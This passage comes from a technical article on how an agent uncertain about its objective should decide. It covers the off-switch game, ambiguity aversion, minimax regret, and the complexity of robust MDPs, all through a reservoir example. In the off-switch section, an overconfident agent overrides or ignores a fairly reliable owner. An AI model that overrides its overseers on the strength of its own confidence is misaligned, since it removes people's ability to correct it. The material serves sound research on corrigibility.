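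This reason for delay disappears if the agent can undo its action. It could then raise the level now, for an expected 0.4 over the first month, and still collect 8 after the owner's return. Option value also doesn't always favour leaving the gate alone. If the rains are about to end and water is running out through an open gate, the agent must close the gate now to keep high water possible.

### The off-switch game

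A person who can stop a machine is another source of evidence about its objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell analysed the machine's side of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can take some action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, which gives a human the chance to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot has only a probability distribution for U, but the human knows U and allows the action exactly when it is positive. Waiting is therefore worth

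$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

which is Good's inequality with the human's decision as the evidence. If the reservoir agent proposes to raise the level at p = 0.6, acting at once has an expected score of 2 and waiting has one of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot lets the human keep control because it is unsure what the human wants. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting.

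The result depends heavily on the human's competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that when humans make mistakes, the robot's incentive to defer depends on how uncertain it is compared with how often the human errs. At the reservoir, an agent that favours raising the level defers only if the owner's probability of deciding correctly is greater than p. If the owner is right 70% of the time, waiting is worth 3 at p = 0.6, which is more than acting at once, so the agent waits. At p = 0.8, waiting is worth 5 and acting at once is worth 6, so the agent overrides the owner. If a design error gave the agent a credence of 0.99, it would ignore an owner who is right 95% of the time.

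A worst-case agent whose credences run from 0.2 to 0.8 would switch itself off rather than let this owner decide, even though the owner is right 70% of the time. At its lowest credence, p = 0.2, letting the owner decide has an expected score of 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.

### How a worst-case agent pays for nothing

In the off-switch game, the owner can only permit or forbid a rise. An owner who can also order the level lowered is more useful to this agent, at least at first. Suppose again that the owner's answer is right 70% of the time and that asking lowers the score by 1. The plan "ask, then obey" then has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 3, whether R or −R is true. The agent asks because this plan guarantees an expected score of 3 at every credence, while leaving the gate alone guarantees 0.

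Suppose the owner answers "high". The standard way to update a credence set is to apply Bayes's rule to each credence separately. The credence of 0.2 becomes 0.14/0.38, or 0.37, and the credence of 0.8 becomes 0.56/0.62, or 0.90. The new range still includes 0.5, and raising the level has a worst expected score of −2.6, so the agent leaves the gate alone. It would do the same after "low". Its final score is −1 under both signs, whereas it would have scored 0 if it had not asked.

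The problem arises because the agent judges the plan in pieces. At p = 0.2, raising the level after "high" contributes −1 to the expected score, and lowering it after "low" contributes +5. At p = 0.8 the two contributions are swapped. The total is 4 at both credences, or 3 after the fee. Once the agent has heard "high", it considers only the first piece and judges it at p = 0.2. Had it heard "low", it would have judged only the second piece, at p = 0.8, because no single credence is the worst case for both.

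A more accurate answer can overcome this, and so can a narrower starting range.

| Starting range | Accuracy of the answer | Range after "high" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 70% | 0.37 to 0.90 | Leave the gate alone |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 90% | 0.69 to 0.97 | Raise fully |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% | 0.61 to 0.78 | Raise fully |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 90% | 0.08 to 0.999 | Leave the gate alone |
| 0 to 1 | 99% | 0 to 1 | Leave the gate alone |

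With a symmetric range, the agent acts on a single answer only if the answer's accuracy exceeds the top of the range. Asking more than once helps if the errors are independent. Each "high" with 70% accuracy multiplies the odds on R by 7/3 at every credence, so two of them move the range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.58–0.96, and the agent raises the level. Each question reduces its payoff, though choosing questions well can keep the number down. Fallible answers cannot change a credence of exactly 0 or 1, so an agent whose range runs from 0 to 1 never learns from them, however many the owner gives. This is awkward because that range looks like the most honest description of complete ignorance.

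An agent that foresees this will not ask, and may even pay to avoid finding out. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent does not know how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. But if the agent learns which urn the coin picked, its probability of black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. A worst-case agent would then decline the bet, so it will pay up to 1 not to learn which urn was picked.

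The same thing can happen at the reservoir. Suppose that 60% of instructions mean high water and that two clerks each copy half of them, one of whom may be much less careful than the other. Raising the level is worth 2 to an agent that doesn't know which clerk copied its instruction. If it finds out, its credence that the instruction means high water could be anything from 0.2 to 1, so it leaves the gate alone.

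Bradley and Steele think no rational agent should have to pay to avoid free evidence. They prefer the more permissive maximality rule, which they prove may allow such a payment but never requires it.

### Keeping to the plan

The simplest fix is for the agent to commit in advance to "ask, then obey". This guarantees it a score of 3 even if its credences range from 0 to 1, because the plan's expected score is the same at every credence. The agent obeys because obeying is part of a good plan, not because it has become more confident about the sign. However, commitment requires the agent to raise the level when its updated credences count against doing so, and it covers only the answers that someone foresaw when making the plan.

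Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, obtain the same behaviour by changing how the agent updates. After seeing the evidence, the agent selects some of its starting credences so that its original plan still looks best, and applies Bayes's rule only to those. At the reservoir, it could discard starting credences below 0.3 after hearing "high". Updating the rest gives a range of 0.50 to 0.90, which makes raising the level acceptable. After "low", it would instead discard starting credences above 0.7.

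A rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1993 keeps only the credences that gave the observed evidence the highest probability. After the answer "high", the agent keeps only the credence of 0.8, updates it to 0.90, and raises the level. But an agent that started with the range 0 to 1 would keep only the credence of 1, so a single answer with 51% accuracy would take it from complete ignorance to certainty.

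### Rectangular sets

The agent can also avoid the conflict by enlarging its set of probabilities at the start. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) define dynamic consistency to mean that if two plans give the same results up to now, and the agent will prefer the first tomorrow whatever it learns, it must prefer the first today. They prove that a worst-case agent satisfies this, together with some standard axioms, exactly when it updates each probability distribution by Bayes's rule and its set is "rectangular". In a rectangular set, the agent can combine any of its probabilities for the next observation with any of its updated beliefs after each observation, even if these come from different distributions. An opponent could then choose the worst case separately after each observation.

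The reservoir agent's original set is not rectangular. The agent's credence in R lies between 0.37 and 0.90 after "high", and between 0.10 and 0.63 after "low". A rectangular set must include a distribution with a credence of 0.37 after "high" and 0.63 after "low". Under that distribution, the owner's answer is right only 37% of the time. With the rectangular set, "ask, then obey" has a worst expected score of about −3.6, so the agent does not ask.

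The agent no longer pays for an answer that it will ignore. But it avoids this by allowing that the owner may be right less than half the time, though it began with good evidence that the owner is right 70% of the time. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the enlargement as adding experts to a panel until the set is rectangular. The reservoir agent has to add some experts who think the owner is usually wrong. Epstein and Schneider themselves acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be limiting in some cases. The smooth rule has the same problem, as *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) shows by deriving a similar condition for it.

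### Infra-Bayesian updating

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of online posts in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by its worst case in the set. At the reservoir, the important part is how the agent updates this set. For each distribution, the agent remembers how probable that distribution made the evidence and what the agent's plan would have earned if the evidence had been different.

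After the answer "high", the agent chooses J to maximise

$$\min_p \Bigl\{\bigl[0.7p - 0.3(1-p)\bigr]J + (7 - 10p)\Bigr\}.$$

The first term is what the agent's current choice contributes. The second is what the agent would have expected to earn by lowering the level after "low". At J = 10 the total is 4 for every p, which is the value of the original plan without the fee. At J = 0 the total falls to −1 when p is 0.8. The agent raises the level, and would also do so if its range ran from 0 to 1.

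So infra-Bayesian updating reproduces the committed agent's behaviour without an explicit promise. Kosoy and Appel designed it for uncertainty about the world, with a known utility function, so to use it here we have to treat the owner's wish as a hidden fact about the world. The agent also has to keep track of answers it did not receive, which can change what it does. Suppose the gate can raise the water but not lower it. The agent could not have earned anything after "low", so the second term is 0. At p = 0.2 the first term is −0.1J, and the best choice is J = 0. Whether the agent now raises the level therefore depends on whether it could have lowered it if the answer had been "low".

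### An argument against ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (published in a journal as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, 2009), see such results as a reason to reject the whole approach. They dispute the view that Ellsberg's subjects were rational and that attitude to ambiguity is a matter of taste. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, which counts a choice as rational if the person who made it would not regret it once the analysis was explained. They argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only until one follows them over time.

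In one of their examples, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. A person can pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. The person then learns whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, bets on black or red for a prize of 10. If the fee is 3, a worst-case agent that keeps to its plans pays it and bets on red, because red and yellow together make up a known two-thirds of the urn. If the fee is 4, the agent doesn't pay and bets on black. In both cases it bets knowing only that the ball is not yellow, and the prizes are the same. Its choice depends on whether it has paid a fee that it cannot get back, which economics teachers train students to ignore. The jammed gate is a similar case.

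Al-Najjar and Weinstein also criticize agents that do not keep to their plans. Agents that fail to foresee their change of mind can end up with a result that is worse in every state than one they could have had, as the reservoir agent does when it pays 1 and leaves the gate alone. Agents that do foresee it avoid information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this unfavourably with a smoker who throws away cigarettes, because the smoker cannot reason a craving away, but the agent made its model of its own uncertainty and could replace it.

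Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that a set is rectangular only for particular kinds of news. In their urn, the probability of black is exactly one third. If the agent is going to learn whether the ball is yellow, a rectangular set must include a distribution in which the probability of black is one ninth. Epstein and Schneider's theory does not specify what an agent with the original set should do with this news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's subjects were misapplying a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory, where people who offer you a bet often know more than you do or can influence the odds.

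In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that none of this is new or embarrassing. Someone who models ambiguity can fully have any two of three things: the freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that the agent will carry out. Epstein and Schneider restrict the first, and Hanany and Klibanoff give up the second. Siniscalchi gives up the third and has the agent plan around its own future choices. He agrees that failing to foresee them is irrational, but denies that refusing information shows a dislike of it. The agent values both information and commitment, and sometimes it can't have both. The reservoir example supports this, since the owner's answer would be worth 4 to the agent if it could bind itself to obey.

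In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) accepts that existing theories of ambiguity aversion fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He proposes that a rational agent should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. In his view, robust choice depends on context, so it can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

Siniscalchi's reply seems stronger for machines than for people, because an engineer can write "ask, then obey" into a controller, while a person who resolves to obey an answer can always reconsider. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would still ask why the agent's judgement should depend on an answer it did not receive. A designer who chose the plan for its guaranteed 3 can answer that the plan needs justifying as a whole.

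The expected-value agent avoids all these difficulties, but only by starting with a single probability. Gilboa and Marinacci report an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that it may be irrational to base important decisions on an arbitrary probability. This probability also determines whether the agent seeks evidence at all. Suppose the agent can justify only a range of 0.2 to 0.8. If it picks 0.5, it asks and obeys, but if it picks 0.7, it raises the level without asking.

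### When the agent can see its rewards

Sometimes the agent sees its reward at each step and can learn from it without an owner. Grand-Clément considers this in the example where a worst-case agent chooses each of two actions half the time. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent does not know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that cannot see its rewards and chooses at random every time has an expected total of 5. An agent that can see them chooses at random once, then repeats the action if it received 1 and switches if it received 0. Its expected total is 9.5 under either candidate, with 0.5 from the first step and 9 from the later ones.

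The advantage disappears if the set of candidates also includes every average of the two. One of these averages gives a reward of 0.5 for both actions, so the agent cannot get more than 5 in total under it, however much it learns. Grand-Clément shows that whenever the set of reward functions is convex and compact, which roughly means that it includes all such averages and its own edges, a fixed policy has the best worst case even for an agent that sees its rewards. A modeller who adds the averages for mathematical convenience may therefore remove the agent's reason to experiment. If the agent cannot see its rewards, adding the averages does not change the worst case, because a policy's score is linear in the reward and is always lowest at one of the original candidates.

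Suppose the reservoir agent receives a trustworthy reward every day for 100 days, worth 0.1 a day at the right extreme level. It can raise the level on the first day and reverse course if the reward is negative. This scores 10 under R and 9.8 under −R, which is better than asking the owner when asking carries a fee of 1. If the candidates are instead all the objectives cR with c between −1 and 1, the objective with c = 0 is zero everywhere, so the experiment has a worst-case score of 0, the same as leaving the gate alone. The worst-case rule therefore ranks the two equally, even though the experiment is better for every c except 0.

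### When the answer may be reversed

An agent can learn the sign of its objective from a reward signal only if that signal is right. During the GPT-2 incident, the model received a reward with the wrong sign at every step of training. An agent that suspects such an error cannot check its objective against a signal that passes through the same code.

An owner's answer can fail in the same way. Suppose the instruction was "keep the reading high", and the agent does not know whether the gauge counts up from the reservoir's floor or down from its rim. Asking reduces its payoff by 1, and the owner just repeats the instruction. The owner would have given this reply under either sign, so the agent has learned nothing. It could learn the sign by looking at the gauge, but not by asking again.

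If the agent suspects that it hears all answers backwards, it can test this by asking a question whose answer it knows. If the owner certainly wants electricity but seems to ask for less of it, the agent is hearing the answers backwards. The test fails if the agent hears only answers about water backwards. It also requires the agent to already know at least one of the owner's wishes. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's result the agent lacks even that, because a competent owner with objective R and a perverse owner with objective −R answer every question alike. An expected-value agent with p = 0.6 that asks such an owner will still raise the level, for an expected score of 1 instead of 2. A worst-case agent with a range from 0.2 to 0.8 that asks will leave the gate alone and score −1.

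## What each rule costs to compute

Anyone can compare the reservoir's few gate settings by hand, but an MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, deterministic policies. Whether an agent can avoid checking them one by one depends on its rule and on whether it is uncertain about the rewards or the transitions.

### Expected value

An expected-value agent that will receive no evidence about its objective averages the candidate rewards and solves one ordinary MDP. One way to do this is by linear programming, which maximises a linear function of several unknowns subject to linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the discounted counts μ(s, a). Any set of non-negative counts belongs to some policy if it balances at every state s′:

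$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a)$$

The left side is the count of visits to s′. The right side is the probability of starting there, p₀(s′), plus the count of moves there from any state. Q is the set of all balanced counts. The agent finds the member of Q with the highest total under the mean reward, then takes each action in a state in proportion to its count. With 10 states and 5 actions, the program has 50 unknowns and 10 equations.

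This takes little compute only because the agent learns nothing along the way. If it expects evidence, its best action depends on its current credence as well as on the state, so it must plan for every credence it might reach. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for agents learning about transitions, such planning is intractable outside narrow special cases. The reservoir is an easy case because it has one unknown with two possible values.

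### The worst case over a list of objectives

A worst-case agent with K candidate reward functions R₁, …, R_K needs only one more unknown, t, and K more constraints. Grand-Clément writes the problem as

$$\max_{\mu \in Q,\; t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, R_i(s,a) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, K.$$

The constraints keep t at or below every candidate's score, so the largest possible t is the best guaranteed score. At the reservoir, the constraints are t ≤ J and t ≤ −J. Adding them gives 2t ≤ 0, so the agent can guarantee no more than 0. A range of credences from p₁ to p₂ is no harder to compute, because it reduces to two candidates, (2p₁ − 1)R and (2p₂ − 1)R.

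The best policy may have to choose between actions at random, as in Grand-Clément's two-action example and at the reservoir with turbines. Running the turbines gently scores 4 on electricity and −1 on the water level, for a worst case of 3. Suppose the agent can instead raise the water level fully, which scores 0 on electricity and +10 on the water level. If it runs the turbines gently with probability 10/11 and raises the water level otherwise, the expected effects on the water level cancel, and it guarantees an expected score of 40/11, or about 3.6.

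This follows from the geometry of linear programs, which always have a best solution at a corner of the set they search. Every corner of Q is a deterministic policy, but the extra constraints cut across Q and create new corners between the old ones. Counting the constraints shows that, with K candidates, some best policy randomises in at most K − 1 states. An agent that doubts only one sign has two candidates, so it needs to randomise in at most one state.

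The other rules are also manageable for a list of candidates, because each combines scores that are linear in the counts.

| Rule | Work for K listed reward functions |
|---|---|
| Expected value | One ordinary MDP |
| Worst case | One linear program |
| Minimax regret | K ordinary MDPs to find the best score under each candidate, then one linear program |
| Hurwicz | K linear programs, each treating a different candidate as the best case |
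| CVaR | One linear program with K further unknowns |
| Smooth rule with concave φ | One convex program, in which any local peak is also the highest |

### Objectives described by constraints

Often nobody can list the candidate reward functions. An engineer may know only that each reward lies within bounds and that one reward exceeds another. Such conditions define a polytope, a flat-sided set of reward functions r with Cr ≤ d for some matrix C and vector d. The worst case for a given policy lies at a corner of this polytope, but upper and lower bounds on just 50 rewards produce 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion.

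Duality makes it unnecessary to list them. For fixed counts μ, finding the worst reward function is itself a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual is a maximisation over a vector z with one entry for each constraint:

$$\min_{Cr \le d}\; \mu \cdot r \;=\; \max_{z \ge 0,\; C^{\top} z = -\mu}\; -\,d \cdot z$$

The agent was already maximising over μ, so it can choose μ and z together in one linear program. The 50 bounded rewards add 100 unknowns, one for each bound. For curved convex sets, Grand-Clément describes similar methods that lead to convex programs.

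None of this requires the set of reward functions to be rectangular, that is, to let the worst case be chosen separately at each state. The set Q of possible counts depends only on the transitions, which are known, and for fixed counts the score is linear in the rewards. The candidate reward functions can therefore link rewards in different states in any way, including by giving them all the same unknown sign.

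One drawback is that the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an unknown number t between 0 and 1 links the rewards in two states, and only the first step counts. The good action in the first state earns 1 − t. In the second state, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 2t − 1. An agent that is certain to start in the second state chooses the safe action. If it is equally likely to start in either state, its best plan is to take the risky action half the time in the second state, because that action earns most when the first state earns least. This guarantees an expected score of 0.25 instead of 0. But if the agent then starts in the second state and plans again, it switches to the safe action, just as the reservoir agent ignores an answer it has paid for.

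### When the transitions are uncertain

Worst-case planning has a reputation for being hard, mostly because of problems with uncertain transitions. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) cites a 2013 proof by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that, for general sets of transition probabilities, even finding the worst case of a single fixed policy is NP-hard. A fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would therefore give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The best policies may also need to depend on the whole history.

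The largest difference between two policies' scores always lies at a corner of the set of possible values when rewards are uncertain, but it can lie inside the set when transition probabilities are uncertain. In an example from Engelen and colleagues, a transition has an unknown probability x, and the scores of two policies differ by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). This difference is 0 at both ends of the range and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. One policy can return to the uncertain step repeatedly, so its score is not linear in x.

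Rectangular sets of transition probabilities avoid much of the difficulty. In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that an agent can then use dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. If an opponent may choose probabilities separately for each state and action, the values satisfy

$$v(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Bigl[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\, v(s') \Bigr].$$

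The agent starts with any guess for v and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. In this case, its best policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The method still works if the opponent chooses separately for each state but must fix the probabilities for all actions there before the agent picks one, though the agent may then have to randomise. Ho and colleagues' algorithms for this second case are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers on common kinds of set, and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

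A rectangular set makes the model less realistic because it ignores links between uncertainty about one transition and uncertainty about others. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the example of patients whose genes affect how they move between several states of health, which links the uncertainties about those transitions.

Finding the worst-case score can become NP-hard again when uncertain rewards are tied to uncertain transitions. Grand-Clément proves this with an example in which the agent has no choices to make. The agent moves once, from a start state to one of n places, and an opponent picks the probability x_j of reaching each place j. The reward for arriving depends on the same probabilities, so that the expected score is −xᵀAx, where A is a table of 0s and 1s recording which pairs of places are connected. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus,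 the lowest possible score is −1 + 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of places that are all connected to one another, so it is −2/3 for a group of three and −3/4 for a group of four. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard, so finding the worst score is too, even though the uncertainty set is rectangular. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, and this source of hardness disappears if they depend only on the current state and action.

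### A new sign at every state

Making the set of reward functions rectangular allows dynamic programming, but it also lets the sign of the reward vary from state to state, when the agent's only doubt is whether the objective is R or −R. Suppose a plan passes through ten different states, earning +1 under R in five of them and −1 in the other five. Without discounting, it scores 0 under both R and −R, so its worst case is 0. With a rectangular set, an opponent can choose −R in the states where the plan would gain and R where it would lose, which makes the worst case −10. The set now allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs across the ten states, of which only two are real candidates.

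For a policy that involves no chance, the two worst cases are

$$-\Bigl|\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, R(s,a)\Bigr| \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, \bigl|R(s,a)\bigr|.$$

The first applies when all states share one sign, and the second when each state has its own. With separate signs, gains and losses can never cancel, so a reservoir agent can't hedge by raising the level for half the year and lowering it for the other half. If it must act at each step, it chooses the action that matters least to anyone.

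A rectangular set makes sense if the owner's instructions for different months could have been garbled independently, but not for a single stray minus sign in the code, which affects every state in the same way. The linear program handles a shared sign without extra work, so there is little reason to accept the distortion in a problem small enough to solve that way. For larger problems, Wang and Si cite work by Gadot and colleagues on linked reward uncertainty with known transitions. In that setting, the worst case acts as a penalty on the policy's counts, and an agent can learn a policy by adjusting it gradually.

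### Why minimax regret is harder

Minimax regret is easy to compute for a list of reward functions, but not for a polytope. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, and gave efficient algorithms for favourable cases. A worst-case opponent chooses only a reward function r. An opponent who wants to maximise regret chooses r and also a rival policy, with counts g, that does well under it:

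$$\max_{r,\; g}\; \bigl( r \cdot g - r \cdot \mu \bigr)$$

The term r · g multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear program. The largest regret is still at a corner of the polytope, but even with duality, the agent has to search for it.

Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which considers only the most damaging pairs of reward function and rival policy. The agent first finds the best policy against a short list of pairs, which may be empty. A second program then finds the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is higher than the policy's regret for every pair already on the list, the new pair is added and the agent finds the best policy against the longer list. Otherwise the agent has found the minimax-regret policy.

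The method finishes quickly at the reservoir when the agent can lower the water to J = −20:

1. With an empty list, every policy seems to have no regret. Say the agent picks J = 10. The worst pair is −R with the rival policy J = −20, for a regret of 30.
2. The agent must now allow for a regret of 20 + J under −R. It picks J = −20, which brings this to 0. The worst pair is now R with the rival J = 10, again for a regret of 30.
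3. The agent adds the regret of 10 − J under R. The two are equal at J = −5, where both are 15. No pair gives more than 15, so the agent stops.

In a larger MDP, the second program is the slow part. It describes the rival policy with a yes-or-no unknown for each action in each state, and the time to solve such programs can grow very quickly. Regan and Boutilier found the exact method feasible only for small MDPs. When they let the yes-or-no unknowns take any value between 0 and 1, the calculation was much faster and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, though the procedure was no longer guaranteed to converge. The exact method's answer improves quickly at first, so an agent can stop early with a good approximation.

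### Computing more to ask less

Regan and Boutilier accepted the extra computation because it helped them choose better questions for the user. For each question, they asked whether the reward for one action in one state was at least the midpoint of its known bounds, so either answer halved the uncertainty about that reward. They compared picking the reward with the widest bounds against a second method, which also considered how often the relevant action was taken. The second method multiplied the width of each reward's bounds by how often the current policy, or the rival policy that could outperform it by the most, took that action in that state, and picked the reward with the highest product. They tried both methods with policies chosen by minimax regret and by the worst-case rule.

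Each of the four procedures ran on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, so each MDP had 50 unknown rewards. Minimax regret with weighted questions reduced the largest possible regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, but proving this took more. By the end, the reward bounds still had about 68% of their original total width. The procedure found an optimal policy while most of the rewards remained uncertain, because most of them could not change which policy was best. Asking about the widest bounds instead left only about 16% of the total width, but reduced regret more slowly.

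The worst-case procedures took much less computing time because each step required solving only two linear programs, but they produced worse questions. Except at the very beginning, the regret procedure even found policies with better worst-case scores than procedures designed to maximise those scores.

A second test involved dividing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 states and 10 actions, so 900 rewards. Each answer took a lot of computation, because a server had to run an optimisation and a simulation to value an allocation. With the faster approximation, which took under 3 seconds per calculation, the regret procedure reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions. Its questions covered an average of 106.5 different rewards, or 12% of the total, compared with 68% for the worst-case procedure with weighted questions.

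These savings may not carry over to an agent that doubts the sign of its objective. In the server problem, Regan and Boutilier assumed that a server never loses by receiving more resources, which fixes the sign in advance. In both tests the bounds on different rewards were independent, so an answer about one reward did not directly narrow the bounds on another. If every reward has the same unknown sign, one reliable answer about any nonzero reward reveals the sign of all of them. An agent that represents sign doubt with independent bounds cannot make this inference, so it has to ask the owner about each state.

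### Later methods for regret

The search becomes shorter if the agent first finds every policy that is best for at least one allowed reward function, since the policy that gives the largest regret by comparison is always one of these. Xu and Mannor could compute minimax regret from this set with a linear program, so the main task is finding the set. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, divide the allowed reward functions into regions, one for each such policy, and move between neighbouring regions until they have visited every region. The running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, and the method was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier one by Regan and Boutilier. The number of policies can be enormous, but in the sign-flip case, where the allowed objectives are cR with c anywhere between −1 and 1, only the best and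 the worst policies for R are needed.

*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) extends the approach to uncertain transitions by using a sample of possible MDPs. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) splits a policy's regret into contributions from each step, so that dynamic programming can be used. In this method an opponent may switch to a different MDP every n steps. A small n gives the opponent too much power, as a rectangular reward set does, but a larger n takes longer to compute. In 250 random medical planning problems, increasing n from 1 to 3 lowered average maximum regret from 0.60 to 0.50, on a scale where the worst method tested for each problem scored 1, and raised average computing time from 5 seconds to 78.

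The paper presented the one-step method as exact when the uncertainties are independent, but in 2023 Rigter and colleagues attached a correction describing an error. Engelen and colleagues have since proved that minimising worst-case regret with uncertain transitions is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, so a fast exact method is unlikely. The problem is hard partly because the regret from a step depends on the best score available afterwards. That score depends on transitions everywhere, so it links the states even when the transitions are independent.

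Minimizing worst-case regret can be hard even for a short list of MDPs if their transitions differ. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove this for deterministic, memoryless policies in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. They reduce from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. They turn any such list of conditions into a set of MDPs for which a policy with no regret exists exactly when the conditions can all hold.

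They also consider an agent that prepares several policies and learns which MDP is real just before it acts. Across their benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. In the sign-flip case, preparing two policies, raise and lower, reduces the regret from 10 to exactly 0 if the owner's answer arrives in time. Engelen and colleagues saw a similar drop when they used a practical shortcut to choose the policies. In a drone-control problem with 1,813 states, a second policy lowered estimated regret from 0.126 to 0.017. Building the policies took about 40 minutes on a laptop, although the general problem is harder than NP-hardness alone implies.

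### What changed in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Earlier algorithms were already fast in the sense used above, so the worst-case rule was already quick to compute for uncertain rewards. But their number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the input, while the new algorithm's step count depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. For a worst-case agent with listed objectives, the step count therefore depends only on the number of states, actions and candidates, however precisely the rewards are specified and however close the discount factor γ is to 1. Grand-Clément notes that most algorithms for discounted MDPs slow down roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ =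 0.999. The new algorithm helps much less with minimax regret over a polytope, where the slow step has yes-or-no unknowns.

The other change is that researchers can no longer use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time, to argue that other hard problems do too. They usually relied on it because NP-hardness implies only that no fast general method exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables.

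Whether P equals NP is still open, so the hardness results for minimax regret stand. But the refutation removes the main argument that computing it must take exponential time. It does not immediately supply a faster method. To use a 3-SAT algorithm of this kind, an agent would have to translate its regret problem into true-or-false variables, and the translation may need so many of them that the speedup is lost.

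## What tests with uncertain rewards have found

A direct test of the expected-value and worst-case rules would give an agent an objective of unknown sign, run it once under each rule, and score both runs under both signs. Researchers have rarely done this. They more often compare a cautious agent with one that takes its reward literally, in a world where something unfamiliar turns out to be harmful, as in the grid worlds for attainable utility preservation. Regan and Boutilier's experiments on questioning users compared two cautious rules but did not include the expected-value rule.

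### Unfamiliar terrain

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues built a simulated world called Lavaland. A designer writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer never considered.

The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It judges a reward function likely to be the true one if following the written reward on the training map would score well under that function. Since the training map has no lava, the robot learns nothing there about whether lava is good or bad. It draws a sample of plausible reward functions and takes the path whose worst score across the sample is highest. This robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had to work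 from 50 raw measurements per square instead of a direct indicator of lava. Both did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that had labels only for dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot went wrong because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference because it had to find simple reward functions that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

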